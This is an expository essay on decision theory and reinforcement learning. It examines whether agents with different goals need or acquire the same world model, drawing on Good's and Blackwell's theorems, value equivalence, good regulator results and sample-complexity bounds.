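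Willoughby, an instrumentalist, thinks that cases with no practical reason for belief are rarer than they look. If Max refused to believe his colleague, he might offend her, seem odd, and miss out on promotions and parties. Removing every such reason requires giving Max hardly any goals, or adding a god who makes sure that his belief doesn't affect them.

Willoughby's own theory, in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2022), gives up the claim that following the evidence is always useful. He compares accurate belief to health. Few people pursue health for its own sake, but it helps with careers, love, dancing and basketball, so people nearly always have a reason to look after it, even as their wants change. He calls such an aim an *embedded goal*. Some goals are more deeply embedded than others. Gathering resources is more deeply embedded than making money, for example, because a prehistoric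 toolmaker needed resources but had no use for money. Even a deeply embedded goal can have exceptions, as with a person in unbearable pain who wants only for it to stop. Accurate beliefs help people to write, eat well and judge whether flattering the boss will work. The habit of following evidence also keeps people in practice for when the stakes are high, and makes them worth trusting.

This is the most defensible version of the instrumental view, because it relies only on the fact that accuracy helps with most of what people do. But it doesn't fully answer Kelly. In McGrath's example, he thinks his cat is outside until his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf, which gives him a strong reason to change his mind. That reason seems to come from her remark rather than from the benefits of being generally accurate. He compares those benefits to those of a seatbelt habit, which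 give him only a weak reason to buckle up when he moves his car from the driveway to a quiet street.

The argument about world models, however, depends less on where the reasons come from than on how much effort it takes to get the evidence. Max has already heard the news, so believing it takes no work. The collector would have to leave the beach and spend time in the kitchen to learn about soot. Willoughby mentions that knowing the state beverage of Delaware could win someone a million dollars on a quiz show, but so could knowing any of a vast number of other facts, and nobody has time to learn them all. Accuracy being an embedded goal gives an agent a reason to be right about whatever it has beliefs about, but much less reason to form beliefs about everything.

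### Good's theorem

Decision theory lets us work out how much a piece of information is worth to a particular agent. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Suppose Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should a gambler prefer the one based on more evidence?

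The statistician I. J. Good answered this question in a three-page note in 1967, but he wasn't the first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an unpublished proof by Frank Ramsey, closely related arguments that Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts $A_j$ without knowing which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true. Before choosing, the agent can make a free observation, with one of the results $E_k$. Good's theorem is that observing first never gives a lower expected utility than choosing at once.

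The proof is short. Let

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

which is the part of act $A_j$'s expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is $E_k$. An agent that chooses at once has to take the same act in all these cases, so the best it can expect is the left-hand side below. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it can expect the right-hand side:

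$$\max_j \sum_k f(j,k) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$$

The right-hand side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still take the same act whatever it saw. The two sides are equal if a single act is best whatever the result, and otherwise looking is strictly better.

The proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers $u_{ij}$, which could stand for pebbles, clean kitchens or anything else, so the theorem holds for any goal that a utility function can represent. But the size of the gain depends on the goal, and it can be zero. If no report about soot would change what the collector does, such a report has no value to it. The theorem therefore includes Bostrom's exception for information that never affects a decision.

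Loewer uses the same mathematics to answer Stich. In his example, Harry can leave home at seven, in time for an eight o'clock flight, or at eight. Harry doesn't know whether his flight is at eight or nine, and there is a 2% chance that the eight o'clock plane will crash.

| | His flight is at 8, and the 8 o'clock plane crashes | His flight is at 8, no crash | His flight is at 9, and the 8 o'clock plane crashes | His flight is at 9, no crash |
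|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Utility of leaving home at 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility of leaving home at 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

If Harry doesn't check the departure time, his best choice is to leave at seven, which has an expected utility of 9.9. If he checks, he will leave at seven for the early flight and at eight for the late one, with expected utilities of 9.8 and 11, so checking first has an expected utility of 10.4. Always believing the wrong time would have an expected utility of 9.0. (Loewer prints 8.9, but his table gives 9.0.) On the day of the crash, Harry would have been better off believing the wrong time, but this doesn't show that checking was a mistake, because it had the higher expected utility when he made the decision.

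The expectations in the theorem come from the agent's own probabilities, which can be badly wrong. Suppose Harry had been fairly sure that his flight was at nine and would have left home at eight without checking. If his flight was really at eight and that plane was very likely to crash, checking the time would harm him on average. Loewer thinks such cases are uncommon, since people who look at accurate timetables catch more trains and doctors who run tests before treatment get better results. He also limits his conclusion to truths that bear on the decisions an agent faces.

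### When it is better not to know

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The observation is free. It takes no money, time, effort or anything else that the agent would mind losing.
- The agent has consistent probabilities, and after seeing $E_k$ it changes its probability for each hypothesis from $P(H_i)$ to $P(H_i \mid E_k)$.
- After looking, the agent still has the same goal, and it chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
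- Looking doesn't affect which hypothesis is true, which acts are available or what they lead to.
- Exactly one of the possible results will occur, and it describes everything that the agent learns.

The theorem fails when evidence has a price. In another of Loewer's examples, one act pays 10 if a certain statement is true, the other pays 8 if it is false, and a wrong choice pays nothing. The statement has a probability of 0.6, so the agent can expect 6 if it acts at once and 9.2 if it first learns the truth. A test that reveals the truth is therefore worth taking only if it costs less than 3.2. How much a given piece of evidence is worth depends on the goal, and for most evidence and most goals it is presumably very little.

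Simply knowing something can also make an agent worse off. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but only because of the suspense. After seeing a free plot summary, the reader would have to settle for the biography. They would know who the villain is and also know that they know it, and this second piece of knowledge is what ruins the novel. McGrath's point about socially useful beliefs is similar, because there too an agent gains or loses by having a belief, apart from anything the belief leads it to do.

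Then there are people who react to what the agent knows. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person will pick if they have no evidence about the contents, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone offers the person a note that names the right box and is 90% reliable. If the person ignores the note, they can be sure of the dollar. If they read it, they will follow it, and their chance of the dollar falls to 90%. (Schwarz uses causal decision theory here, which judges acts by their effects.)

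More ordinary examples involve bargaining. Suppose a sailor owns only a boat worth 100 coins, and there is an even chance that a storm will sink it tonight at its mooring. The sailor's utility is the square root of their wealth, which makes them averse to risk. Without insurance, their expected utility is $\tfrac12\sqrt{100} + \tfrac12\sqrt{0} = 5$. An insurer offers to pay the sailor 50 coins if the boat sinks, in return for 50 coins if it survives. The sailor would then have 50 coins either way, and a utility of about 7.1. Now suppose a perfect forecast is free, and the insurer can see whether the sailor has read it. A sailor who has read it would want the deal only if a storm was coming, so the insurer withdraws the offer, and the sailor's expected utility falls back to 5. The loss comes entirely from the insurer's reaction, since a sailor who read the forecast in secret could insure only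 against a real storm and expect a utility of about 8.5.

Exceptions like these may not matter much to an agent that deals with no one, but agents that live among others will meet them often. Which truths those agents are better off not knowing will depend on their goals and on whom they deal with.

### Which information to get first

Good's theorem compares getting information with not getting it. But an agent with limited time has to compare sources of information, and the statistician David Blackwell published the main result on this in the early 1950s.

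An information source gives readings, and for each state of the world $s$ it has some probability $P(a \mid s)$ of giving reading $a$. Blackwell's theorem is that source A is at least as good as source B for every decision problem exactly when adding noise to A can produce B. More precisely, there must be a rule $G(b \mid a)$ for randomly replacing each reading $a$ with a reading $b$ such that, in every state,

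$$P_B(b \mid s) = \sum_a G(b \mid a)\,P_A(a \mid s)$$

The rule may depend on the reading but not on the state of the world.

One half of the theorem is easy to see. If such a rule exists, an agent with source A can apply it, get readings just like B's, and then do whatever it would have done with B, so it can't do worse with A, whatever it wants. The other half is harder to prove. If no such rule exists, an agent does strictly better with B in at least one decision problem.

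Suppose one weather sensor is always right about whether a storm is coming and another is right 80% of the time. Flipping the perfect sensor's reading at random one time in five reproduces the worse sensor, so if both are free, the perfect one is at least as useful for any goal. But this argument doesn't rank most pairs of sources, because neither is a noisier version of the other.

Suppose the sea around the island is either stormy or calm and has either many fish or few, and that all four combinations are equally likely. Sensor A always reports the weather correctly, and sensor B always reports the fish correctly. A sailor earns 1 for correctly guessing the weather, and a fisher earns 1 for correctly guessing whether there are many fish. Their expected earnings are:

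| | No sensor | Sensor A (weather) | Sensor B (fish) | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fisher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Adding noise to sensor A's readings can't reproduce sensor B's. A gives the same reading in a storm with many fish as in a storm with few, so any random rule applied to that reading is equally likely to produce a given output in both states, while B distinguishes them. For the same reason, adding noise to B's readings can't reproduce A's. By Blackwell's theorem, each sensor is therefore more useful than the other for some goal, and the sailor and the fisher have such goals. An agent with both sensors can ignore either one, so having both is at least as good as having one, whatever the goal.

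If the sensors are free, neither agent has a reason to refuse the second one. But neither gains anything from it, so neither would buy it even at a price of 0.01. The sailor would then know all about the weather and nothing about the fish, and the fisher the reverse. Their models would not contradict each other, but they would cover none of the same facts.

The sailor and the fisher would choose different sensors even if the weather and the fish were related. Suppose calm seas have many fish 80% of the time and stormy seas only 20% of the time, with storms still as likely as not. Sensor A now lets the fisher guess right 80% of the time, and sensor B does the same for the sailor. Each sensor is useful to both agents, as defenders of the overlap premise expect in a richly connected world. But the sailor would still choose A first and the fisher B, because each would then have perfect information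 about what it cares about, and the other sensor would again be worth nothing to it. The connection between weather and fish makes a difference only if an agent can't get its preferred sensor, or if that sensor is unreliable enough for the other to add something.

This changes with a more demanding goal, such as that of a harbourmaster who earns 1 only for guessing both the weather and the fish correctly. If weather and fish are again independent, the harbourmaster expects 0.25 with no sensor, 0.5 with either one and 1 with both, and so would pay for both. If the sailor and the fisher had goals like this, they would end up with the same information. With their actual goals, neither has a reason to refuse free information, but they would choose different sensors first, and if each had to stop after one, they would learn about different things.

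## How many goals it takes to fix a single model

The sailor doesn't need the fish sensor and the fisher doesn't need the weather sensor, but the harbourmaster needs both. As an agent's goals become more varied, fewer models of the world will work for all of them, and eventually only one may remain. Reinforcement learning researchers have found that one goal is enough to reach this point in some kinds of world, while others can take as many goals as there are states.

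### When two models are equally good

Suppose a boat drifts from the island to one of three coves, which the collector values at 0, 5 and 10. In one model, the boat always lands at the cove valued at 5. In another, it lands at the worst cove half the time and at the best cove the other half. The models disagree completely about where the boat lands, but drifting has an expected value of 5 in both, so the collector can plan equally well with either.

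Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such models *value equivalent*. Their definition refers to the Bellman update, a calculation that a planning agent repeats many times. The agent starts with a function $v$ that gives every state a number. For a policy $\pi$, the update replaces $v$ with

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,]$$

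where $A$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, $S'$ is the next state according to the model, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Whatever function the agent starts with, repeating the update brings it closer and closer to the value function of the policy. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every update that combines one of the policies with one of the functions. An agent that uses only those policies and functions will reach the same conclusions with either model.

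A second function can distinguish models that the first could not. Suppose the cleaner wants sponges and values the three coves at 0, 8 and 2. The average value of drifting is then 8 under the first model and 1 under the second. If the true averages are 5 for the collector and 5.2 for the cleaner, only one model fits both. The collector's average implies that the probabilities are $t$, $1-2t$ and $t$ for some number $t$. The cleaner's average is then $8(1-2t) + 2t = 8 - 14t$, which equals 5.2 only if $t = 0.2$. So the boat lands at the middle cove 60% of the time and at each of the others 20% of the time.

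The same thing happens in larger worlds. Every new policy or function adds equations that an adequate model has to satisfy, so the set of adequate models can shrink but never grow. The true model satisfies all the equations and therefore always stays in the set. With enough policies and functions, it is the only one left. (If the agent is unable to represent the true model, it may end up with no adequate model at all.)

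In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 pairs of a state and an action. For each pair, the transition function gives ten probabilities that add up to 1, so nine of them are free to vary. That makes 9 × 40 = 360 free numbers. Suppose the agent's policies distinguish all four actions in every state, for which it is enough to have four policies that each always take a different action. Each value function then supplies one equation for each of the 40 pairs:

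| Independent value functions | Free numbers left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 360 |
| 1 | 320 |
| 5 | 160 |
| 9 | 0 |

A function doesn't help if it gives every state the same number, because its average is then the same in every model. It also doesn't help if it is a weighted sum of earlier functions, with or without a constant added. Occasionally a function determines more of the model than usual. If the collector's average were 10, for example, the boat would have to land at the best cove every time. An agent that considers only one policy learns much less from each function, because it never separates the effects of different actions. Even nine functions would leave it with 270 free numbers.

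Nine functions need not come from nine goals. A single goal can supply many, because every policy has its own value function and a planner passes through a series of them on the way to a good policy. But even a large number of goals can supply very few functions if the goals are similar. Suppose the ten states are the combinations of two tides and five sizes of pebble pile. If a thousand goals depend only on the tide, and the tide turns regardless of what anyone does, their value functions also depend only on the tide. Together they remove no more free numbers than one would. How much a set of goals narrows down the model therefore depends more on their variety than on their number.

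### A small model fitted to its use

Grimm and colleagues were more interested in letting an agent use a simpler model than in forcing it towards the true one. They argue that if an agent has limited capacity and needs only certain policies and functions, it should use its capacity to get those right.

They tested this in "four rooms", where an agent navigates a grid, "catch", where it catches a falling object, and "cart-pole", where it balances a pole on a moving cart. In each environment, they collected data by taking random actions and fitted two kinds of model to the same data. The first was fitted to predict all transitions as accurately as possible, and the second to give accurate Bellman updates for a chosen set of functions. They then computed a policy from each model and tested it in the real environment.

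The researchers also restricted how complex the models could be. In four rooms and catch, a model had to route all its predictions through fewer intermediate variables than there were states. In cart-pole, the models were neural networks with similar bottlenecks. When the chosen set consisted of value functions of randomly generated policies, the models fitted to their use led to better policies than the general ones at every setting in four rooms and catch, with the largest advantage under the tightest restrictions. The fitted models also did better in catch and cart-pole, in some cases by a wide margin, when the researchers instead drew the functions from those the agent could represent.

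The most accurate small model may not be the most useful one, because a model that spreads its errors over all transitions may make some of them where they matter. Grimm and colleagues prove that even when a perfectly adequate model is within the agent's capacity, fitting to all transitions can select a different model that is more accurate overall but worse for the agent's purpose. They also suggest that several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, learn models fitted to their use.

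This is a problem for the affordability premise, because a collector and a cleaner with limited capacity would do best with different models even if they had seen the same data. The experiments give a concrete reason why an efficient learner would specialize, but they don't show that learners do so on their own, since the researchers chose what each model had to get right.

### Preparing for an unknown game

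An agent can specialize its model if it knows exactly what it will use the model for, but it can't specialize in the same way if it has to store information before it knows the purpose. The best-known attempt to show that success requires a model didn't account for this difference.

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In their setting, a regulator observes the state of a system and acts, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator aims to make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that does this perfectly, without needless randomness, always takes the same action in the same state. If two actions it took in the same state led to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable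 by always choosing the action whose outcome was already more common.

They called such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) objects that a regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model by this definition. Richens and colleagues similarly object that a regulator could count as a model even if it took the same action in every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the complete state of the system, so it has nothing to infer.

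Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees only some data about the system and maximizes expected utility. The data affect its best action only through the probabilities they imply for the system's state. A regulator without needless complexity therefore behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities and chosen its action from them alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this step to regulators that minimize entropy. Both results describe only the regulator's behaviour, so a lookup table with the right entries would satisfy them without calculating any probabilities.

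The second step is about what the agent has to remember. Suppose a handyman studies the sky every morning, writes a short note, and receives an order in the afternoon that must be carried out using only the note. There are three kinds of sky, which imply a 10%, 30% or 70% chance of a storm. If the only possible order is to take the boat out when a storm is less likely than not, the note has to distinguish the 70% sky from the other two, but not those two from each other. Now suppose the order might instead be to accept or refuse a bet that costs 2 coins and pays 10 if there is a storm. The bet is worth taking if the chance of a storm is above 20%, so the note must also distinguish 10% from 30%. Two possible orders are therefore enough to require a note that shows which of the three probabilities applies.

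Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. Each possible order is a game. Suppose that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best play differs in at least one game. Then an agent that plays every game as well as possible must store enough to recover the probabilities. If the agent is also under pressure to store as little as it can, it stores only the probabilities. The theorem has four conditions: the agent makes the best possible decisions, its information arrives in more than one batch, it is under pressure to store less, and later information can select among a varied enough set of games.

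We learn more about memory from this than from Conant and Ashby's theorem, and it gives the demand premise some support. A collector with a single final goal may still not know whether tomorrow's work will involve sailing, bargaining or repairing a rake, and each of these is a different game. But the agent has to store probabilities only for the part of the world that the games depend on. If no order ever concerns soot, the note doesn't need to include it. Wentworth also points out that the agent may encode the probabilities in any way, so two handymen with the same orders would store the same information but might not share concepts.

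The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about rich games. A comparison with a result that lacks this assumption shows why. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) require only that an agent, from suitable starting points, keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, as a thermostat does when it holds a room between 19°C and 25°C. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it senses things. These beliefs are sets of possibilities rather than probabilities. For instance, an observer might read a thermostat's two settings as the beliefs that the room is on the cool side and that it is on the warm side.

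The theorem covers nearly every successful regulator, but only because it requires so little of a model. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs may be trivial, which lets them account for simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. They also say that the observer imposes the model from outside, and that different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same agent. If an agent has no unique model in this sense, we are unlikely to be able to show that it shares a model with another agent.

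### One agent with a long list of goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices, also relies on a rich set of tasks. Its tasks are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices among such sequences. If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, its policy determines every transition probability $P$ to within

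$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The tide turns with probability 0.2. A perfect agent for goals with up to 101 subgoals must have this probability right to within about 0.06. With up to 10,001 subgoals, the margin of error falls to about 0.006. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one has a margin of about 0.08 at 101 subgoals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to get right because a small absolute error can be large compared with the probability, so an imperfect agent may have no information about some unlikely transitions.

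Richens and colleagues tried this in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The original proof uses goals that offer huge numbers of alternative sequences, but Cifuentes has since shown that goals offering only two are enough, so the agent can be somewhat less versatile.

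The proof needs a single agent that can handle all these tasks, so the theorem still doesn't cover a collector and a cleaner that each have only one goal.

### Reading a model out of action values

Many agents learn only how good each action is and never build an explicit model. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work out when someone could nevertheless recover a model from what such an agent has learned. The *action value* $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect, given goal $g$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the agent's policy from then on. It satisfies

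$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[\,r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\,]$$

The term in square brackets is the value of arriving in state $s'$, including the immediate reward and everything that follows. An outsider who knows the agent's action values, policy and rewards can calculate this term. The only unknowns are the transition probabilities, and each goal gives one equation for each state-action pair, as in the ten-state example.

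The researchers solve these equations with a method they call *P-learning*. It adjusts a model of the world until the model fits the agent's action values, the reverse of ordinary Q-learning, which adjusts action values to fit the world. If the equations have several solutions, the simplest version of P-learning finds the one closest to its starting guess. So where the agent's values don't determine what the world is like, the extracted model reflects the assumptions of whoever extracted it.

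In a deterministic world, every action leads to exactly one state, so an action's value equals the value of that state. If no two states have the same value, a single goal is enough to identify where each action leads. Letcher and colleagues prove that this condition holds for almost every reward function in a finite deterministic world. If each state's reward were chosen at random from a continuous range, the probability of a tie would be zero.

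An ordinary goal often doesn't fix a single model. Suppose an agent wants only to reach the hut, and gets a reward of 1 when it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a place one step from the hut is worth 0.9 and a place two steps away is worth 0.81. If the north cove and the south cove are both two steps away, they are equally good for the agent's goal, so its action values can't show which cove a path worth 0.81 leads to.

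Giving each place its own small bonus would break the tie, but the agent would then have to learn its action values very precisely. If the coves were worth 0.810 and 0.812, an error of 0.001 in those values could make the coves impossible to tell apart. A different random reward for every state is also an odd goal, much like the ones drawn by coin flips.

A single goal with a more natural reward, one that falls off with distance from a target along a bell curve, is also enough for almost every position of the target. Exact ties occur only if the target is in a special spot, such as halfway between two places that are otherwise alike. An agent that wants to be as near the hut as possible may therefore reveal the whole map, while one that cares only about being inside reveals less.

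In stochastic worlds, where an action can lead to several states, one equation is usually not enough. Letcher and colleagues prove that having as many goals as states is enough for almost every choice of rewards. A set of plain goals, one for reaching each state, is also enough, apart from exceptional combinations of policy and discount factor. The ten-state world would therefore need at most ten goals, or nine if the calculation uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1.

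Far fewer goals are enough if the randomness is local, so that each action can lead to at most $N$ states. Then $N-1$ goals are enough if the outsider knows which states those are, and $2N-1$ if not, again for almost every choice of rewards. For a robot that always ends up in one of five nearby squares, four goals would be enough in the first case and nine in the second, even if its world had a million squares. This helps the argument that different goals lead to the same knowledge, because real objects mostly move to nearby places. But the result depends on rewards that differ from state to state throughout the world, and a collector's rewards don't. If the kitchen has no effect on pebbles, two states that differ only in whether the kitchen is clean are worth the same to the collector, so its action values contain no information about what scrubbing does.

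A single goal can also be insufficient no matter how thoroughly the agent plans for it. Suppose no boat ever leaves the three coves, and an agent collects 0, 1 or 2 pebbles an hour there for ever, depending on the cove. In one world, the boat is equally likely to drift to each cove. In another, it drifts to the first or the last with equal probability. The average is 1 pebble an hour in both worlds. An outsider could examine the action values of every policy, with every discount factor, and still not know which world the agent was in. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some worlds with this structure, no single reward function avoids the problem.

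### Experiments with mazes, an arm and a car

The theorems mostly assume exact action values, which real agents don't have. To see what happens in practice, Letcher and colleagues trained agents in several small environments, extracted a model from each, and used the models to work out new policies.

In a grid of four rooms with 68 open squares, one goal was enough to recover the deterministic version exactly, once the researchers had given every square its own random penalty. They then added wind, so that moves went in the intended direction half the time and sideways otherwise. Using a model recovered from four goals, they could plan for two new goals to within about 1% of the best possible result. However, they had built in the knowledge that each move could end only in the current square or one of its four neighbours, which reduced the unknowns for each move from 68 to 5. In a third version,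 four squares teleported the agent to a random place in the opposite room. With 20 goals, the result was within about 0.1% of the best possible, although the theorem guarantees success only with 68 goals.

The next environment, Reacher, is a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on just four goals, each to bring the fingertip close to a particular point. None of its rewards depended directly on how fast the joints were turning. Its action values were fairly poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only about 0.0001. This is probably because action values can be wrong in size but still consistent with one another, and P-learning searches for a world in which they are consistent.

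Policies worked out entirely inside this model came close to the best possible performance on three new goals: reaching a point twice as far away as any in training, putting the joints at particular angles, and reaching a particular velocity. The researchers also trained networks of six depths and seven widths, and found that agents that earned more reward had more accurate models almost without exception (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98). In this environment, at least, the premise that successful learners acquire the knowledge holds up well.

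The most direct evidence about different goals comes from MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities. They then extracted a model from each agent, and the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

This is close to the experiment needed to test the overlap premise, since the two agents differ only in their rewards. Each agent's values contained information about a variable that was not part of its rewards. The models agree, and they also have the same coverage, which is harder to achieve.

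But the two agents could hardly have learned about different variables. The car's state is just its position and velocity, and both agents need to know both. The car gets up the hill only if it is moving fast enough, and how its speed changes depends on where it is on the slope. The agents' goals require the same knowledge because there is little else to know in this world. Letcher and colleagues conjecture only that agents with a few narrow goals tend to learn about all the variables that depend on one another. A car with a radio would be a better test, if one agent's goals involved the radio and the other's didn't.

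The figure of 42 compares squared errors, so in ordinary distance the models are about six and a half times closer to each other than to the truth. If the agents had made independent mistakes, their models would have been further from each other than from the truth. They are much closer, so the models are wrong in nearly the same way. Most of the error must therefore come from something the agents share.

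Several things could explain why the two extracted models resemble each other. Both agents used the same network design and settings, and both began by acting entirely at random, so their early experience was probably similar. Both models were also extracted with the same method, which started from the guess that the next state is almost identical to the present one. In a single step, the car moves at most 0.07 units along a track 1.8 units long, so a model in which nothing ever moved would predict the next position quite well. Two extracted models that still partly reflected this guess would be alike for reasons unrelated to what the agents learned.

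This can't be the whole explanation, because planning would fail in a model where nothing moves. The researchers used the position-trained agent's model to plan for new goals, such as reaching the top of the hill without exceeding a certain speed, and the plans worked well. The agent's values must have contained information about how the car moves. Models extracted from untrained copies of the agent would help show how much the shared setup contributed.

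Each agent also had four goals rather than one, so the experiment leaves open whether a car whose only goal was to reach one position would have learned as much as one whose only goal was to reach one speed.

Finally, an agent can't necessarily use the information that a researcher can extract from it. The Reacher agent chose its actions by comparing action values for the four goals it had trained on. It had no values for a velocity goal and no way to compute them, so it could not have pursued one by itself. The researchers had to extract the model and plan with it. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has the same limit. Someone with the right tools can reuse such a model, but the agent that learned it may still have to learn the next task from scratch.

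## The cost of modelling everything

In MountainCar, the only things to know are a position and a velocity, and almost any learner has the capacity to model both. If agents could model the whole real world this thoroughly, they would all cover the same things, whatever their goals. The affordability premise requires only that learners have enough capacity for what they need to achieve their goals, but the less capacity they have, the more it matters what they keep.

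### Agents inside their worlds

No agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains it. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that such a model would have to include the agent in every detail, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent.

Even without a self-model, an agent lacks the space to model everything else in its world. Suppose a world consists of 30 switches, and ten of them make up the agent. The other 20 switches have about a million settings, while the agent's ten have only 1,024, so each setting of the agent has to stand for about a thousand settings of everything else.

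More memory wouldn't always help. In one of MIRI's examples, a mapmaker tries to draw the final route of a road that a crew is still building. The crew reads the map and deliberately builds a different route, so no map can be right, however much the mapmaker knows.

A small agent's errors may also be harmful. Bayesian learners usually start with a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. If the truth is too big for an agent to represent, it can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis. But MIRI points out that its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may misjudge hidden variables and causes. So two agents that start with different hypotheses could see the same evidence and never settle on the same concepts.

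A small agent can avoid part of the problem. MIRI allows that it might know the true laws of physics and how the world began, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, illustrates this. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, so a table with 512 entries contains the entire rule. But to predict one cell's colour 100 steps ahead, an agent may need to know the present colours of 40,401 cells. Two agents in this grid could both know the rule perfectly and still have very different knowledge if they had followed different patches.

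Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, named the general idea the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. They propose that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. If so, an agent may be unable to learn the best fixed policy, and may do better to keep updating a rough one as its circumstances change. They repeat the point in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses the idea of a small agent in a big world to explain why agents need to keep learning.

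*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. The agent is a finite machine running inside an unbounded world, much as a pattern of cells can run a program inside the Game of Life. However large the machine is, there are sequences of inputs and outputs it can't produce.

Lewandowski and colleagues also define a goal for such an agent, called *interactivity*. It is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. The researchers prove that an agent's capacity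 limits its interactivity and, for a practical version of the measure, that an agent does worse if it ever stops learning.

Every embedded agent has limited capacity, but whether it needs to keep learning depends on its goal. A collector that has learned to search whenever the tide is low can stop learning and lose nothing. If an agent has to keep overwriting its model, however, the model will mostly reflect what the agent has done recently, which also depends on its goals.

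### The cost in data

Suppose a newcomer can explore the island before it learns its goal. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, work out how many days of exploration it needs in worlds that fit in a table, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. Each day has $H$ steps, each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. After exploring, the newcomer gets a reward function and has to find a policy whose expected total reward for the day is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

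If the reward function could be anything at all, the number of days needed in the worst case is about

$$\frac{H^3\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\epsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Ridel and Cohen prove that no method can do better, and an earlier method already does this well. For a single reward function, the corresponding figure is

$$\frac{H^3\,|S|\,|A|}{\epsilon^2}$$

An agent that must be ready for any goal needs more data than an agent with a single goal, by a factor roughly equal to the number of states. With 1,000 states, it needs about 1,000 times as much.

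The difference arises because planning for one goal requires only the average value of the state that follows each action. Trying an action a hundred times is enough to estimate this average to within about a tenth of the typical spread in values, however many states could follow. But the agent needs to know roughly how likely each next state is to be ready for every goal. If 1,000 states are possible, a hundred tries will leave at least 900 unseen.

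An agent between these extremes has to be ready for any goal on a long list. The list can be as long as some fixed power of the numbers of states, actions and steps, so with 1,000 states it could contain a million goals. At high accuracy, preparing for the whole list takes about as much data as preparing for one goal, because the chance of getting an average badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of tries. An agent needs only a few times more data to make a million averages reliable than to make one.

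If preparing for a million goals takes few more resources than preparing for one, an agent that is unsure what it will need has little reason to specialize early, which supports the argument for goal-independent world models.

The result does depend on how high the accuracy is. The full bound for the list has a second term:

$$\frac{H^3\,|S|\,|A|}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^4\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\epsilon}$$

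The second term is $H|S|\epsilon$ times the first. For a world with 1,000 states and ten steps a day, where the most an agent can earn in a day is 10, the bounds compare as follows:

| Permitted shortfall $\epsilon$ | Data for one goal | Data for a long list of goals | Data for any goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1.1 | 1,000 |

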